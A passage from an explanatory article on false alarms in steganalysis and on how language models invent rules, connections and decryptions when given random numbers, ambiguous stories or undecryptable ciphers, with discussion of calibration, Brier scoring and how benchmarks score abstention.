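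The limit applies to a single file. If a sender alters many files independently, their relative entropies add up. For a hundred files with ε = 0.1 each, the total is 10, and the minimum miss rate falls from 93% for one file to about 0.1% for the whole batch.

Nobody can calculate ε for real photographs because nobody can write down P_C, which depends on what people photograph, which cameras they own and how they edit the results. Researchers instead estimate the difference between ordinary and altered files from examples, so a detector built this way depends on which examples they chose.

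### One file in ten thousand

Even a good detector gives poor results when hidden data are rare. Suppose that 1 file in 10,000 holds hidden data, and that a detector flags 90% of those files and 1% of ordinary ones. In a collection of a million files:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files with hidden data | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary files | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

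Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged files, about 0.9%, contain hidden data. A flag is evidence of hidden data because it multiplies the odds by 90, but that raises them only from 1:9,999 to about 1:111.

Catching every altered file would barely help, because still only about 1% of the flags (100 of 10,099) would be real messages. For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one ordinary file in 11,000. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 45% of the files flagged by both would contain real messages. But two detectors that both react to plain backgrounds will make many of the same mistakes.

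Overall accuracy is misleading here. The detector is right on 99.0% of the files, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 99.99%.

### Two million pictures from eBay

News reports had claimed, without offering evidence, that terrorists were hiding messages in images on internet auction sites. To check, Provos and Honeyman downloaded more than two million images linked to eBay auctions and ran them through Stegdetect, a detector they had written to recognise the statistical traces of three popular hiding programs (*Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, 2001).

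Provos and Honeyman first tried Stegdetect on about 1,500 photographs from a single digital camera, and it raised no false alarms. It missed about 2% of the images altered with one hiding program, 15% to 60% of those altered with another, and around 60% of those altered with the third. Smaller messages were harder to detect. They accepted these high miss rates because they expected hidden messages to be rare, which would make false alarms more damaging.

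Stegdetect flagged about 17,000 of the two million eBay images, or 0.85%. (Elsewhere the report gives the share as over 1%, which would be more than 20,000.) If the false alarm rate on the camera's photographs had also been 0.85%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 1,500 photographs would have been about three in a million. So either people were hiding thousands of messages in auction pictures, or Stegdetect raised false alarms more often on auction pictures than on photographs straight from that camera.

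Provos and Honeyman thought most of the flags were false alarms. Many web images had much lower quality than the camera's images, and drawings or paintings with plain backgrounds could trigger the detector. A statistical test couldn't confirm this, so they tried to extract any hidden messages.

About 15,000 of the flags pointed to the same hiding program. It protects its data with a password, so Provos and Honeyman used about sixty computers to guess passwords from a dictionary. The program also stores a check value of at least 40 bits, which a wrong password matches only about once in a trillion guesses. One test run used a dictionary of 577,000 words. Trying all of them on 15,000 images takes about nine billion guesses, with a less than 1% chance of even one coincidental match. A single match would therefore have made it nearly certain that the image contained hidden data.

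To check that the computers were working properly, Provos and Honeyman added "tracer" images with messages they had hidden themselves. The search found only the tracers' passwords.

The researchers couldn't use password guessing to check the flags for one of the other hiding programs, because its files contain too little information to test a guess. With a large dictionary, every image produced some passwords that appeared to work. Codebreakers have the same problem with ciphertexts that are too short.

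Provos and Honeyman offered three explanations for finding no messages:

- There was no significant use of steganography on the internet.
- People were using hiding programs that Stegdetect couldn't detect.
- Everyone who hid a message had chosen a password that wasn't in the dictionary.

They thought lack of use was the most likely explanation. An earlier study had found that nearly 25% of computer passwords were guessable, so the search should have found at least a few messages. If eleven of the 15,000 images had held messages, and each password had a 25% chance of being guessable, the chance of finding none would have been 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. Finding none is therefore reasonable evidence that no more than about ten of the images held messages.

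That estimate assumes that people who hide messages choose their passwords independently and as carelessly as everyone else. One careful person could have posted fifty images with the same strong password. Provos and Honeyman also argued that, even if most people used undetectable programs, some would have used the popular ones. That argument is plausible for casual users, but less plausible for the terrorists in the news reports. The search covered only eBay, so it was weak evidence about the rest of the internet.

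Later tests of Stegdetect make it more plausible that the flags were false alarms. In *A study on the false positive ratio of Stegdetect*, Khalind, Hernandez-Castro and Aziz (2013) ran a later version on 40,303 pictures from Google's image search and 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They assumed that almost none contained hidden data. At the default sensitivity, Stegdetect flagged about 9% of the Google pictures and 13% of the pet photographs. At the lowest setting they tried, it flagged about 1% of each set. At the highest, it flagged 62% of the Google pictures and 82% of the pet photographs.

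At some settings, the results for cats and dogs differed by more than chance would explain. With the sensitivity at 3.2, for example, Stegdetect cleared 40% of the cat pictures but only 35% of the dog pictures. Hidden messages are an unlikely explanation. Khalind and colleagues mention that the pet pictures may have been processed before publication, and processing greatly affects Stegdetect's results.

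### Photographs from another camera

Detectors have improved since 2001, and many now learn from thousands of pairs of ordinary and altered images. These detectors can do very well on new photographs like those they trained on but fail on photographs from other sources. Researchers call this problem cover-source mismatch, where a "cover" is an ordinary file. *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, by Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne, reviews it systematically.

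In *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (2026), Abecidan, Itier and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They took photographs by three Flickr users, each with a different camera. For each user, they trained one detector on that person's own photographs and another on unedited photographs from a research collection, using the same compression settings as the user's files for both training sets. They also tested several remedies. One was to train on a mixture of photographs processed in eight different ways. Another, their own method, TADA, used 500 unlabelled images from the user to estimate how that person's photographs had been processed, then processed the research photographs the same way before training.

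The table gives the approximate share of wrong answers. Half of the test images held hidden data, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

| Training images | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own photographs | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Unedited photographs, same compression | 38% | 33% | 46% |
| Mixture of eight kinds of processing | 15% | 10% | 37% |
| Processing imitated with TADA | 8–10% | 9–12% | 25–28% |

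Detectors trained on the right photographs did so well partly because the hidden messages were large. When trained on the wrong photographs, the Canon detector performed close to chance, even though the kind of alteration was the same. TADA helped most on average, but with it the detector still misclassified one Canon image in four.

A detector that learns from unedited photographs what noise looks like without hidden data has the wrong baseline for smoothed photographs. Every camera sensor adds faint noise to a picture, and at first the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in the next. Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average of itself and its neighbours. Adjacent averages share some of the same pixels, so their noise becomes similar. Sharpening subtracts part of the neighbouring pixels, which pushes the noise in adjacent pixels in opposite directions. Hidden data also disturb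 these patterns, but usually by less than ordinary editing does.

Abecidan and colleagues tested this more directly by applying a single smoothing filter to photographs before compressing them. A detector trained on unfiltered photographs did no better than guessing on the filtered ones. Its error rate was 50 percentage points higher than that of a detector trained on filtered photographs. With a sharpening filter, the gap was 27 points. TADA reduced these gaps to 2 points and zero, respectively.

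Flickr users don't publish their editing steps, and neither do most people whose files an investigator might examine. TADA doesn't need that information, but it assumes that all the images were processed the same way. A folder of pictures collected from many websites would violate that assumption.

### Promising a false alarm rate in advance

An investigator who needs a very low false-alarm rate could in principle check it by running the detector on ordinary images. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would require about three million images without a single false alarm, and the result would hold only for similar images.

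Levecque, Klein and colleagues, in *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)*, tried to derive the false alarm rate from theory instead. They studied only JPEG images saved at the highest quality setting, which make up about 15% of uploads to Flickr. When a program decompresses such an image, it rounds the results to whole numbers. In images without hidden data, the rounding errors follow nearly the same distribution whatever the camera or editing. Hidden data changes that distribution. Their detector compares an image's rounding errors with the expected distribution and calculates a p-value, so the user can set the false alarm rate by choosing the p-value threshold.

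The false alarm rate stayed within the guaranteed limit on a million artificial images made of independent random pixels, but exceeded it on real photographs. Levecque and colleagues suspected that the cause was smooth areas such as clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are so alike that their rounding errors aren't independent. They also found that the errors vary slightly with a pixel's position, which the theory had left out.

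The revised detector skips smooth areas and compares the rest with rounding errors from about a hundred real photographs instead of the theoretical distribution. With these two changes, the promised false alarm rates held on 70,000 real photographs, down to below one in 10,000. But the detector gave no answer for 3% of the images because too little of them was left to analyze. At low false alarm rates, it also missed many more altered images than an older detector whose false alarm rate nobody could guarantee.

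Levecque and colleagues call a test inconclusive when it doesn't reject the hypothesis that an image is ordinary, even though their program then labels the image as ordinary. The label is a convenience for sorting files. An unflagged image may still hold a message that was too small to detect, or one hidden by a method that doesn't change the rounding errors.

### Which files an error rate describes

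The detector in the base-rate calculation had a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. How much a user should trust its flags depends on the collection. The table shows the share of flagged files that contain hidden data, with the hit rate fixed at 90%.

| | 1% false alarms | 9% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 file in 10,000 holds data | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 file in 10 holds data | 91% | 53% |

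An investigator who searches the laptop of someone known to use hiding software might reasonably expect one file in ten to hold data. A flag is then strong evidence, provided that the detector's false alarm rate really is 1% on the owner's photographs. If that rate is 9%, as it was for Stegdetect on Google's pictures, a flagged file is only slightly more likely than not to hold data. The hit rate can also change with the source of the files, so the real uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

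A noise verdict on a string has the same weakness. Suppose a model calls 99% of random byte strings noise and reads 95% of English sentences in hexadecimal. Its error rates could be far worse on inputs those figures don't cover, such as part of a corrupted log file, which isn't random but holds no message, or a note in a romanised form of a language the model has rarely seen. A more varied test set doesn't guarantee good results everywhere either. The mixture of eight kinds of processing brought the error rate on the Nikon photographs down to about 10%, but left it at 37% on the Canon ones.

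The base rate of hidden messages may differ even more between strings and photographs. Nearly all auction pictures hold nothing, so "nothing hidden" is a safe default for them. But someone who pastes a string into a chat window often has some reason to suspect a message, and that reason will be much stronger on a puzzle forum than at a help desk for damaged files.

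## What language models do when there is nothing to decode

Steganalysts measure false alarms by running a detector on files they know to be ordinary. Researchers can test a language model the same way, by giving it an input that contains no message and checking whether it reports one. In one simple experiment of this kind, they give the model short lists of numbers and ask it for a rule instead of a message.

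### Rules for random numbers

Ishikawa and colleagues prepared 724 number series. Of these, 262 followed a simple rule exactly, such as adding 1 each time. Another 262 followed such a rule except that one number was off by one, as in 8, 10, 10, 11, 12. The remaining 200 were random. In half of the random series, the numbers could be anything from 1 to 99. In the other half, each number was 1 to 10 higher than the one before.

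The researchers showed five models the first five numbers of each series and asked them to explain "the regularity" in one sentence. They then had one of the models, OpenAI's o3, sort all 3,620 answers into descriptions that fit the numbers, descriptions that didn't, and statements that the series was random. In a trial with 21 descriptions that the researchers had also judged, o3 disagreed with them only once about whether an answer was acceptable.

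Every model explained every arithmetic series correctly. On the 100 series with no order, the models gave an acceptable answer only 27% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 never did. Their usual mistake was to propose a rule that simple arithmetic disproves. For example, GPT-4.1 said that 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 alternates between adding 31 and subtracting 24. That works for the first three numbers, but the fourth would then be 40, not 25.

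Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3 and o4-mini, made fewer of these mistakes, but some were more elaborate. For the same five numbers, o3 described two interwoven sequences, one of which starts at 2 and grows by 4, then 16, then 36, but that would make its second number 6, which isn't in the list. o4-mini factored 33 as 3 × 11 and 51 as 3 × 17, then called 11 and 17 successive primes, although 13 lies between them. In other answers, the two models cited atomic numbers, tarot cards, football players, the Bible and telephone country codes, none of which matched the series.

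### Rules that fit by accident

Some of the rules did fit. In the trial, o3 explained the random series 85, 1, 3, 34, 1 using the digits of 85. Their greatest common divisor is 1 and their difference is 3, which gives the second and third numbers. The fourth number, 34, has that difference as its first digit. Its second digit comes from adding 8 and 5 to get 13, then adding 1 and 3 to get 4. The process then starts again with 34, whose digits have a greatest common divisor of 1.

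This rule fits all five numbers, and the researchers accepted it as a correct description, but the fit is a coincidence of the kind codebreakers get when they allow themselves too many choices. Suppose o3 could have picked each of the four operations from a list of a hundred simple ones, which gives 100 million possible rules. The four places after 85 can be filled with numbers from 1 to 99 in about 96 million ways, so on average about one of those rules will fit any given set of numbers.

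Other accepted rules had even less content. For the series 4, 13, 22, 32, 40, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the gaps between the numbers repeat in a cycle of four. Five numbers have only four gaps, so this rule fits any five numbers.

Five numbers from 1 to 99 carry about 33 bits, and the choices in a one-sentence rule can easily add up to more than that. Ishikawa and colleagues used five numbers because a formula can too easily fit four, while six make the randomness more obvious. Their success rates still include some lucky fits. In the main experiment, o3 described 86, 24, 59, 48, 32 as two interwoven series, one falling by 27 and the other rising by 24. The rising series has only two numbers, and any two numbers fit a rule of this kind. The falling series has three, and the third fits by chance in about one random series in 200. There was about a 40% chance that at least one of the 100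 random series in the test would have this property.

### Permission to say "random"

Ishikawa and colleagues then repeated the experiment, adding a sentence to the prompt to tell the models they could answer "random" if they found no significant regularity. The table shows the results for the 100 series that had no order. Answers not counted in either column of a pair are rules that o3 accepted as fitting.

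| | False rule, first prompt | "Random", first prompt | False rule, "random" allowed | "Random", "random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 5 | 17 | 83 |
| o3 | 48 | 28 | 6 | 87 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 14 | 3 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69 | 17 | 70 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 | 100 | 0 | 14 | 86 |

A single sentence removed most of the false rules for four of the models. Gemini called more series random than before, but it gave false rules just as often and gave fewer rules that fit.

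Allowing models to answer "random" did no harm on clear patterns. The three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini) still explained at least 98% of the series in each exactly regular group. A series with a single wrong number, such as 8, 10, 10, 11, 12, resembles a message with a misprint, so "random" describes it poorly and is close to a false noise verdict. No model gave that answer under the first prompt. Once the prompt allowed it, however, o4-mini called 31% of the nearly arithmetic series random, as well as 59% of the series whose gaps would grow steadily, as in 4, 7, 11, 16, 22, if not for one wrong number.

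The study counts these answers as successes, on the grounds that a series with an error has no clear regularity. This makes the new prompt look better than it was. On the series with growing gaps and one wrong number, o4-mini's success rate rose from 64% to 86%, but the share of series for which it gave an acceptable rule fell from 64% to 27%. For o3, that share fell from 64% to 51%. Some of the rules no longer given may have been as empty as Gemini's four-step cycle, so the real loss is probably smaller than these figures. Scoring only the random series would not have revealed this loss.

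The models also had trouble with random series whose numbers always rise. When allowed to answer "random", Llama 3.3 did so for 86% of the series with no order but only 17% of the rising ones, and GPT-4.1 did so for 83% and 38%. A rising series does have some structure, and a model could correctly have said only that each number is a little larger than the last. Instead, the models often invented a more specific rule.

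### Connections between ordinary facts

Number series have no meaning. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied the related mistake of seeing a connection between meaningful facts when the evidence doesn't support one. They adapted three psychology tasks, gave each to about 100 people, and ran each 100 times on nine language models.

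In the first task, the participant reads 39 statements about animals from two groups and picks a group to recruit a teammate from. One group has 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the other has half as many of each, 9 good and 4 bad. In the second task, the participant reads news about two companies, one with 16 good reports and 8 bad, the other with 8 good and 4 bad, and picks which company's stock to buy. Since the ratio of good to bad is the same for both options in each task, Mai and colleagues reasoned that an unbiased participant would pick the smaller set half the time.

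The third task consists of two short stories. In one, emails between your boss and a coworker suddenly increase the day before you learn that you won't be promoted. In the other, the owners of three competing building firms stay at the same bed and breakfast and later all raise their prices, which makes you money as a shareholder. The participant rates how likely the events are to be connected, from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain".

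| | Chose group with fewer statements | Chose company with fewer statements | Average rating of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.3 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.1 |

The models leaned further than people on all three tasks, by 31 percentage points, 9 points and one point on the rating scale. The effect varied a lot between models in the investment task, where Gemma leaned the other way.

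How much of this is an illusion depends on the baselines. If two groups have equal proportions of good deeds, it can be reasonable to prefer the one with more evidence. Laplace's rule, a standard way of estimating a rate from a small sample, adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives 19/28 (67.9%) for the larger group and 10/15 (66.7%) for the smaller. A participant using this rule would choose the larger group every time and look completely biased on this test. The second story has a similar problem. Three competitors who spend time together and then all raise their prices are behaving like a cartel, so a rating above 4 is not obviously a mistake.

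The control experiments are more convincing. Mai and colleagues changed the larger group to 16 good deeds and 8 bad, so that the smaller group was now slightly better, even by Laplace's rule. Four models chose the smaller group only 22% to 35% of the time. When the groups were the same size and one had a clearly better record, the same models usually chose it. This suggests they could use proportions, but the number of good deeds often had more influence on their choices.

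In control versions where the story made clear that the decision about the promotion came before the emails, or that the firms had set their prices before the visits, the four models' average ratings fell to about 2.6. In versions with direct evidence of a connection, they rose to between 6.6 and 7. The models were therefore responding to the evidence. But GPT-5.2 gave the ambiguous stories 6.2, much closer to its rating for stories with direct evidence than to its rating for stories where the timing ruled out a connection.

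Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effect in the first and third tasks but did not remove it. Mai and colleagues also tried to change the models' behaviour by adjusting their internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity down into many separate "features" that researchers can often match to a topic or a style of reasoning. First they reminded the model in the prompt to weigh proportions or consider other explanations, and noted which ten features changed most. Then they removed the reminder and adjusted those features directly.

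In three small models, this raised the share of choices for the smaller animal group by 18 to 29 points and lowered the ratings of the stories by 8% to 25%. The result shows that the tendency depends on internal signals that researchers can change without changing the evidence. It gives weaker support to the idea that the models had recognised the lack of a connection all along. The reminder for the first two tasks stated that total numbers were irrelevant, so the features may simply reflect that instruction.

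All three tasks required an answer, and the researchers excluded replies that didn't commit to one. A reply such as "the evidence doesn't favour either company" would not have counted. They excluded at most 10% of replies for any model and task. The experiment therefore measures which way models lean when they have to answer, but not how often they would decline if they could.

### Cipher tests in which every text has an answer

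Ciphers are closer to the strings that people paste into a chat window. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,358 test items, made by encrypting 262 short texts in nine ways. The texts imitate private records such as passport details and bank transactions. The ciphers are simple, and include reversing the text, shifting each letter by 13 places and swapping neighbouring characters. For each item, the model is given three other texts in both plain and encrypted form, then has to decrypt a new one.

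Every item in the benchmark has an answer. Li and colleagues wrote a decryption program for each cipher to make sure that the original text could be restored, and left out modern encryption because it was too hard for the models of the time. The prompt requires a plaintext in a fixed format, and only an exact match counts as correct, so a model that says it can't decrypt the text scores zero, as does one that invents a plaintext. Because every input contains a message, the benchmark can measure how well models decrypt, but not how often they claim to find a message when there is none.

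The best score was 45%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by 41% for OpenAI's o1. Both models are from 2024, and their scores are now only of historical interest, but their errors are still informative. The models often replaced words with synonyms, which no letter-by-letter rule could have produced. They appear to have decrypted part of a text and guessed the rest from context.

To test this, Li and colleagues made the 40 most predictable texts less predictable, for example by changing "Card Number: 9876 5432 1098 7654" to "Card Numbr: 9876 54-32 1098 765four". On six of the ciphers, Claude's score fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's fell from 24% to 6%. Length can't explain much of Claude's drop, even though some of the altered texts were longer, because in another comparison it scored nearly the same on short and long texts (49% and 48%). A good part of its success on ordinary texts must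 have come from knowing what such texts usually contain.

This kind of guessing helps when there is a message and the guess is right. It becomes dangerous when the text is unusual, because a wrong guess reads as smoothly as a right one. Bean and Helm's program had the same weakness when it ranked fluent but wrong readings of a spy's message above the correct one.

### AES without the key

Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, included texts that the models had no way to read. They encrypted 501 texts with each of nine methods, from Morse code to AES with a random 128-bit key that the models never received. One item in nine therefore held no message the models could recover, although the benchmark doesn't treat these items separately.

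The correct reply to an AES item would have been that nobody can decrypt it without the key, but Maskey and colleagues gave no credit for this. They compared each reply with the original text, using exact matches and three measures of similarity, so every model scored zero or close to it on exact matches. They scored cipher identification separately, so a model that wrote "This is AES, and I can't read it without the key" could earn a point only for naming the cipher.

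One of the similarity measures scores invented text slightly higher than an empty reply. It counts the single-letter changes needed to turn the reply into the original text, divides by the length of the longer of the two, and subtracts the result from one. An empty reply scores exactly zero. Maskey and colleagues found that lorem ipsum scores about 0.18, because any two stretches of ordinary writing have some letters in the same order. They sensibly treated scores around that level as completely wrong.

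On the AES items, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.21 and GPT-4o scored 0.19. Unrelated English sentences of about the right length would score about the same, but refusals could too, since they also share some letters with the original text. The published scores don't separate the two, so we can't tell from the benchmark how often models invented decodings for its 501 unreadable texts.

The wording of the prompts made invention more likely. The simpler prompt described the model as an expert in breaking ciphers and instructed it to provide "the most reasonable partial result" if it couldn't decrypt the whole text. A second prompt, with worked examples, called for "the closest possible decryption". AES has no closest decryption, because a wrong key produces gibberish and, without the key, there is no way to tell which English sentence is closer to the original. One of the worked examples paired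 a long AES ciphertext with its plaintext, a passage about a city skyline at night, but gave no key. A model that followed this example would respond to AES ciphertext by writing a paragraph of English.

The benchmark also puts RSA in the same "hard" category as AES, but its RSA texts can be decrypted. RSA encrypts with a key that anyone may know and decrypts with a key that only the owner has. Its security depends on a number so large that nobody can find its two prime factors. Maskey and colleagues used 3233, which is 53 × 61. Anyone who knows those factors can calculate the secret key, 413.

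Solvers don't need to do that, because the program encrypted each character separately. A capital A always becomes 2790 and a space always becomes 1992, so this is a simple substitution cipher written in numbers. The prompt with worked examples includes a sentence in both plain and encrypted form, from which a reader could copy the numbers for most of the alphabet. Still, no model got more than about 1% of the RSA texts right.

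A model that replied "this can't be decrypted" to both groups would therefore have been right 501 times and given 501 false noise verdicts. The benchmark would have scored the correct and incorrect replies alike at zero. AbstentionBench gives models credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions, but neither cipher benchmark gives credit for abstaining.

Partly correct decodings raise a similar problem. Given a simple alphabet shift of a sentence that begins "Patients with hypertension should monitor", GPT-4o mini produced "patience with your expectations should monitor" and got the rest almost right. The output scored 0.95 for similarity, which Maskey and colleagues cite as a sign of strong comprehension. But the cipher shifts every letter by the same amount, and reversing that shift doesn't turn the encrypted "hypertension" into "your expectations". A user can't tell which words the model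 decoded and which it made up.

### Why the models answered

One explanation is that the prompt presumes there is something to find. A person who hears "Explain the regularity in these numbers" will also look for one, and may feel obliged to offer something. The number series are good evidence for this, because the researchers changed only one sentence and false rules became rare in four of the five models. The prompts in the two cipher benchmarks presume a message even more strongly, but neither benchmark included a prompt that allowed for no message, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

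The prompt can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 70 false rules with permission to say "random" and 69 without it. Speech recognizers sometimes produce sentences from silence, even though no one has asked them to explain anything.

Another possibility is that a model can't tell whether there is anything to find. When allowed to answer "random", o4-mini did so for 93% of the series with no order, but also for 59% of the series with steadily growing gaps and one wrong number. It could separate noise from a perfect pattern very well, but was much worse at separating noise from a damaged one. Making the model more willing to say "random" won't fix this, because it would see fewer patterns in noise but miss more real ones.

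The older models had the same difficulty with ciphers. Bacon's cipher replaces each letter with a group of five As and Bs, and anyone with the standard table can read it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.20 for similarity on these texts and 0.21 on AES, both close to the score for lorem ipsum. Its failure to decrypt a text was therefore no evidence that the text was unreadable, and the most it could accurately report was that it had failed to read it.

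A model may also give a bad answer that it is able to recognise as bad. Under the first prompt, o3 explained 100 random series, and later, as the judge, it rejected 48 of its own explanations. Ishikawa and colleagues take this as a sign that o3 offers patterns it can recognise as wrong. The judge did have an advantage, because the researchers had told it that each series was random. But it also accepted 24 of the rules that o3 had given for random series, so it wasn't rejecting every rule automatically. To reject a false rule, it only had to compare the rule with five numbers, which o3 also had when it gave the rule.

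This still doesn't show that o3 knew its answer was wrong when it gave it. It may not have checked, just as a student who can mark an exam correctly may miss the same mistakes while writing one. The study of unsolvable mathematics problems gives this explanation some support, because it found separate internal signals for recognising a problem and for admitting it. But that study used contradictory problems, and Ishikawa and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals.

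The three explanations probably apply in different proportions to different models. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 rarely or never answered "random" until the prompt allowed it, and then did so for more than 80% of the series with no order, so the wording of the request mattered most for them. The wording barely mattered for Gemini. o3 might have avoided many of its false rules by checking its answer before giving it, even if the user's question stayed the same.

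### Older and newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. The number-series experiments tested o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. The cipher benchmarks mainly used models from 2024. The newest models in the four studies are GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but Mai and colleagues tested them on animals, companies and suspicious coincidences, not on strings. None of the four studies covers GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.1, the model that read Urquhart's poems.

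Newer models are much better at decryption, but OpenAI's models have not steadily improved at handling text that cannot be decrypted. GPT-5.2 was less biased than GPT-5 in the choice between companies, about as biased in the choice between animal groups, and more likely to find a connection in the two stories.

When Fable worked on Urquhart's longer poem, it left the letters CONERTHTO unread, although it could have guessed at them from the rest of the rhyming poem. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, from a solution that the testing company chose to publish, and Urquhart's numbers did hold a message. It can't show how often Fable would find a poem in numbers that held no message.

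## Calibrated confidence and the choice between "no message" and "I cannot tell"

A verdict that an input is noise is more useful with a probability attached, because being 95% sure and being 60% sure can justify different decisions about whether to keep searching for a message. The probability helps only if it is accurate, and nobody can check that from a single verdict.

Suppose a model judges 200 inputs to be noise, each with 95% confidence, and the tester knows where every input came from. If 180 of the verdicts are right, the model is overconfident, because it was right only 90% of the time. Users would have expected 10 mistakes at that confidence, and the model made 20. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each verdict independently had a 95% chance of being right, the number of right verdicts would have a standard deviation of about 3, and 180 is more than three standard deviations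 below the expected 190. With only 20 verdicts, getting 18 right instead of the expected 19 would not have shown that the model was overconfident.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 95% of its "95%" verdicts are correct, 60% of its "60%" verdicts are correct, and so on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this definition to a 1982 paper by Philip Dawid about weather forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Calibration, like a detector's false alarm rate, is defined relative to a particular collection of inputs.

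### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score measures how accurate a set of probabilities is. Let p be the model's stated probability that an input holds no recoverable message, and let y be 1 if that is true and 0 if it isn't. The score for one input is (p − y)², and the tester averages it over all inputs. Lower scores are better. If the model states a probability of 95%, it scores 0.0025 when the input holds no recoverable message and 0.9025 when it does hold one.

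The 200 verdicts above have an average score of 0.0925. If the model had said 90% each time, its score would have been 0.09, and if it had said 100%, 0.1. The accurate figure does best, and this holds in general. If a share q of the inputs really are noise, the average score for saying p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model's choice of p affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q. If the tester used the plain distance between p and y instead of its square, saying 90% would score 0.18 and saying 100% would score 0.1, so the model would do best by claiming to be certain.

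### Calibrated but useless

If 800 of 1,000 strings are noise, a model that gives every string an 80% chance of being noise is perfectly calibrated. But it gives the same probability for 48 45 4C 4C 4F, which is HELLO in hexadecimal ASCII, as for a record of dice rolls, so it can't help anyone decide which strings to keep.

A second model assigns a 98% probability of noise to 750 of the strings, of which 735 are noise, and 26% to the other 250, of which 65 are noise. It is also perfectly calibrated, and much more useful. Its Brier score is about 0.06, compared with 0.16 for the model that always gives 80%. Sorting the strings lowers the score because q(1 − q) is small for a group that is nearly all noise or nearly all messages.

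Sometimes a solver can do no better than the base rate. If two correspondents send blanks on nine days out of ten and encrypt everything with a one-time pad, an interceptor should give a 90% probability of a blank every day. Giving every input the same probability is a fault only when the inputs contain information the solver could have used to tell blanks from messages.

A well-calibrated model can still invent decodings. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, reports each model's calibration error alongside its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could make up every answer, assign each one 0% confidence, and have a calibration error of zero. Similarly, a model could invent a message for a sequence of dice rolls, assign it 0% confidence, and be perfectly calibrated.

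Some training methods use the Brier score as part of the reward. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a model states an answer and a confidence p and receives y − (p − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance c of being right and the model honestly reports c, its average reward is c². That is never negative, so the model has no reason to withhold a hopeless answer. To get a model that abstains, Arora and colleagues had to add a cutoff below which it withholds the answer.

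### A claim about the input and a report about the solver

"No message" is a claim about the input, while "I cannot tell" describes what the model was able to work out from it. If a weak model answers "I cannot tell" and a stronger model later finds a message in the same string, the weak model's answer was still accurate.

The two replies therefore need different scoring. A tester can check a "no message" verdict against the record of how the input was made, and use the Brier score if the model gave a probability. An abstention contains no claim about the input to check. It helps if the model would otherwise have given a wrong answer and does harm if the answer would have been right. Testers usually report both coverage, which is the share of inputs on which the model doesn't abstain, and the error rate on those inputs. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) takes this approach, and treats lower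 coverage as a failure only if it also reports the error rate.

Counting abstentions alone can hide the loss of good answers. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), researchers added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompts of 13 models, which then declined 272 more questions that did have answers. The models' earlier answers to those questions had scored 0.70 on average for overlap with the correct text, compared with 0.75 for the questions they went on answering. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the example made the models more reluctant to answer but not detectably better at choosing when to decline.

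Merging abstentions with noise verdicts causes a different problem. Imagine three models tested on 100 random strings and 100 readable messages.

| | Random strings: "no message" | Random strings: "can't tell" | Messages: read correctly | Messages: "no message" | Messages: "can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Model C | 90 | 10 | 60 | 2 | 38 |

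A benchmark that counts both "no message" and "I cannot tell" as abstention gives all three models the same score, since each declined all the random strings and 40 of the messages, even though Model C is clearly the best. Model A wrongly classified 40 readable messages as noise. Model B's replies contained no false statements, but they never gave anyone a reason to stop searching.

*AbstentionBench* merges "no message" and "I cannot tell", and later studies such as *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) and *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) use much the same judge model. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) merges even more, because its accuracy figure counts correct answers and correct abstentions together. One of its tests has 100 questions that all call for abstention, so a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would score 100%.

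Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, told models to write "I don't know" if they judged a mathematical problem unsolvable. That wording is inaccurate when a model has found the flaw in the problem. Liu and colleagues partly made up for this by also asking for a reason and checking whether it was correct.

### Why guessing pays

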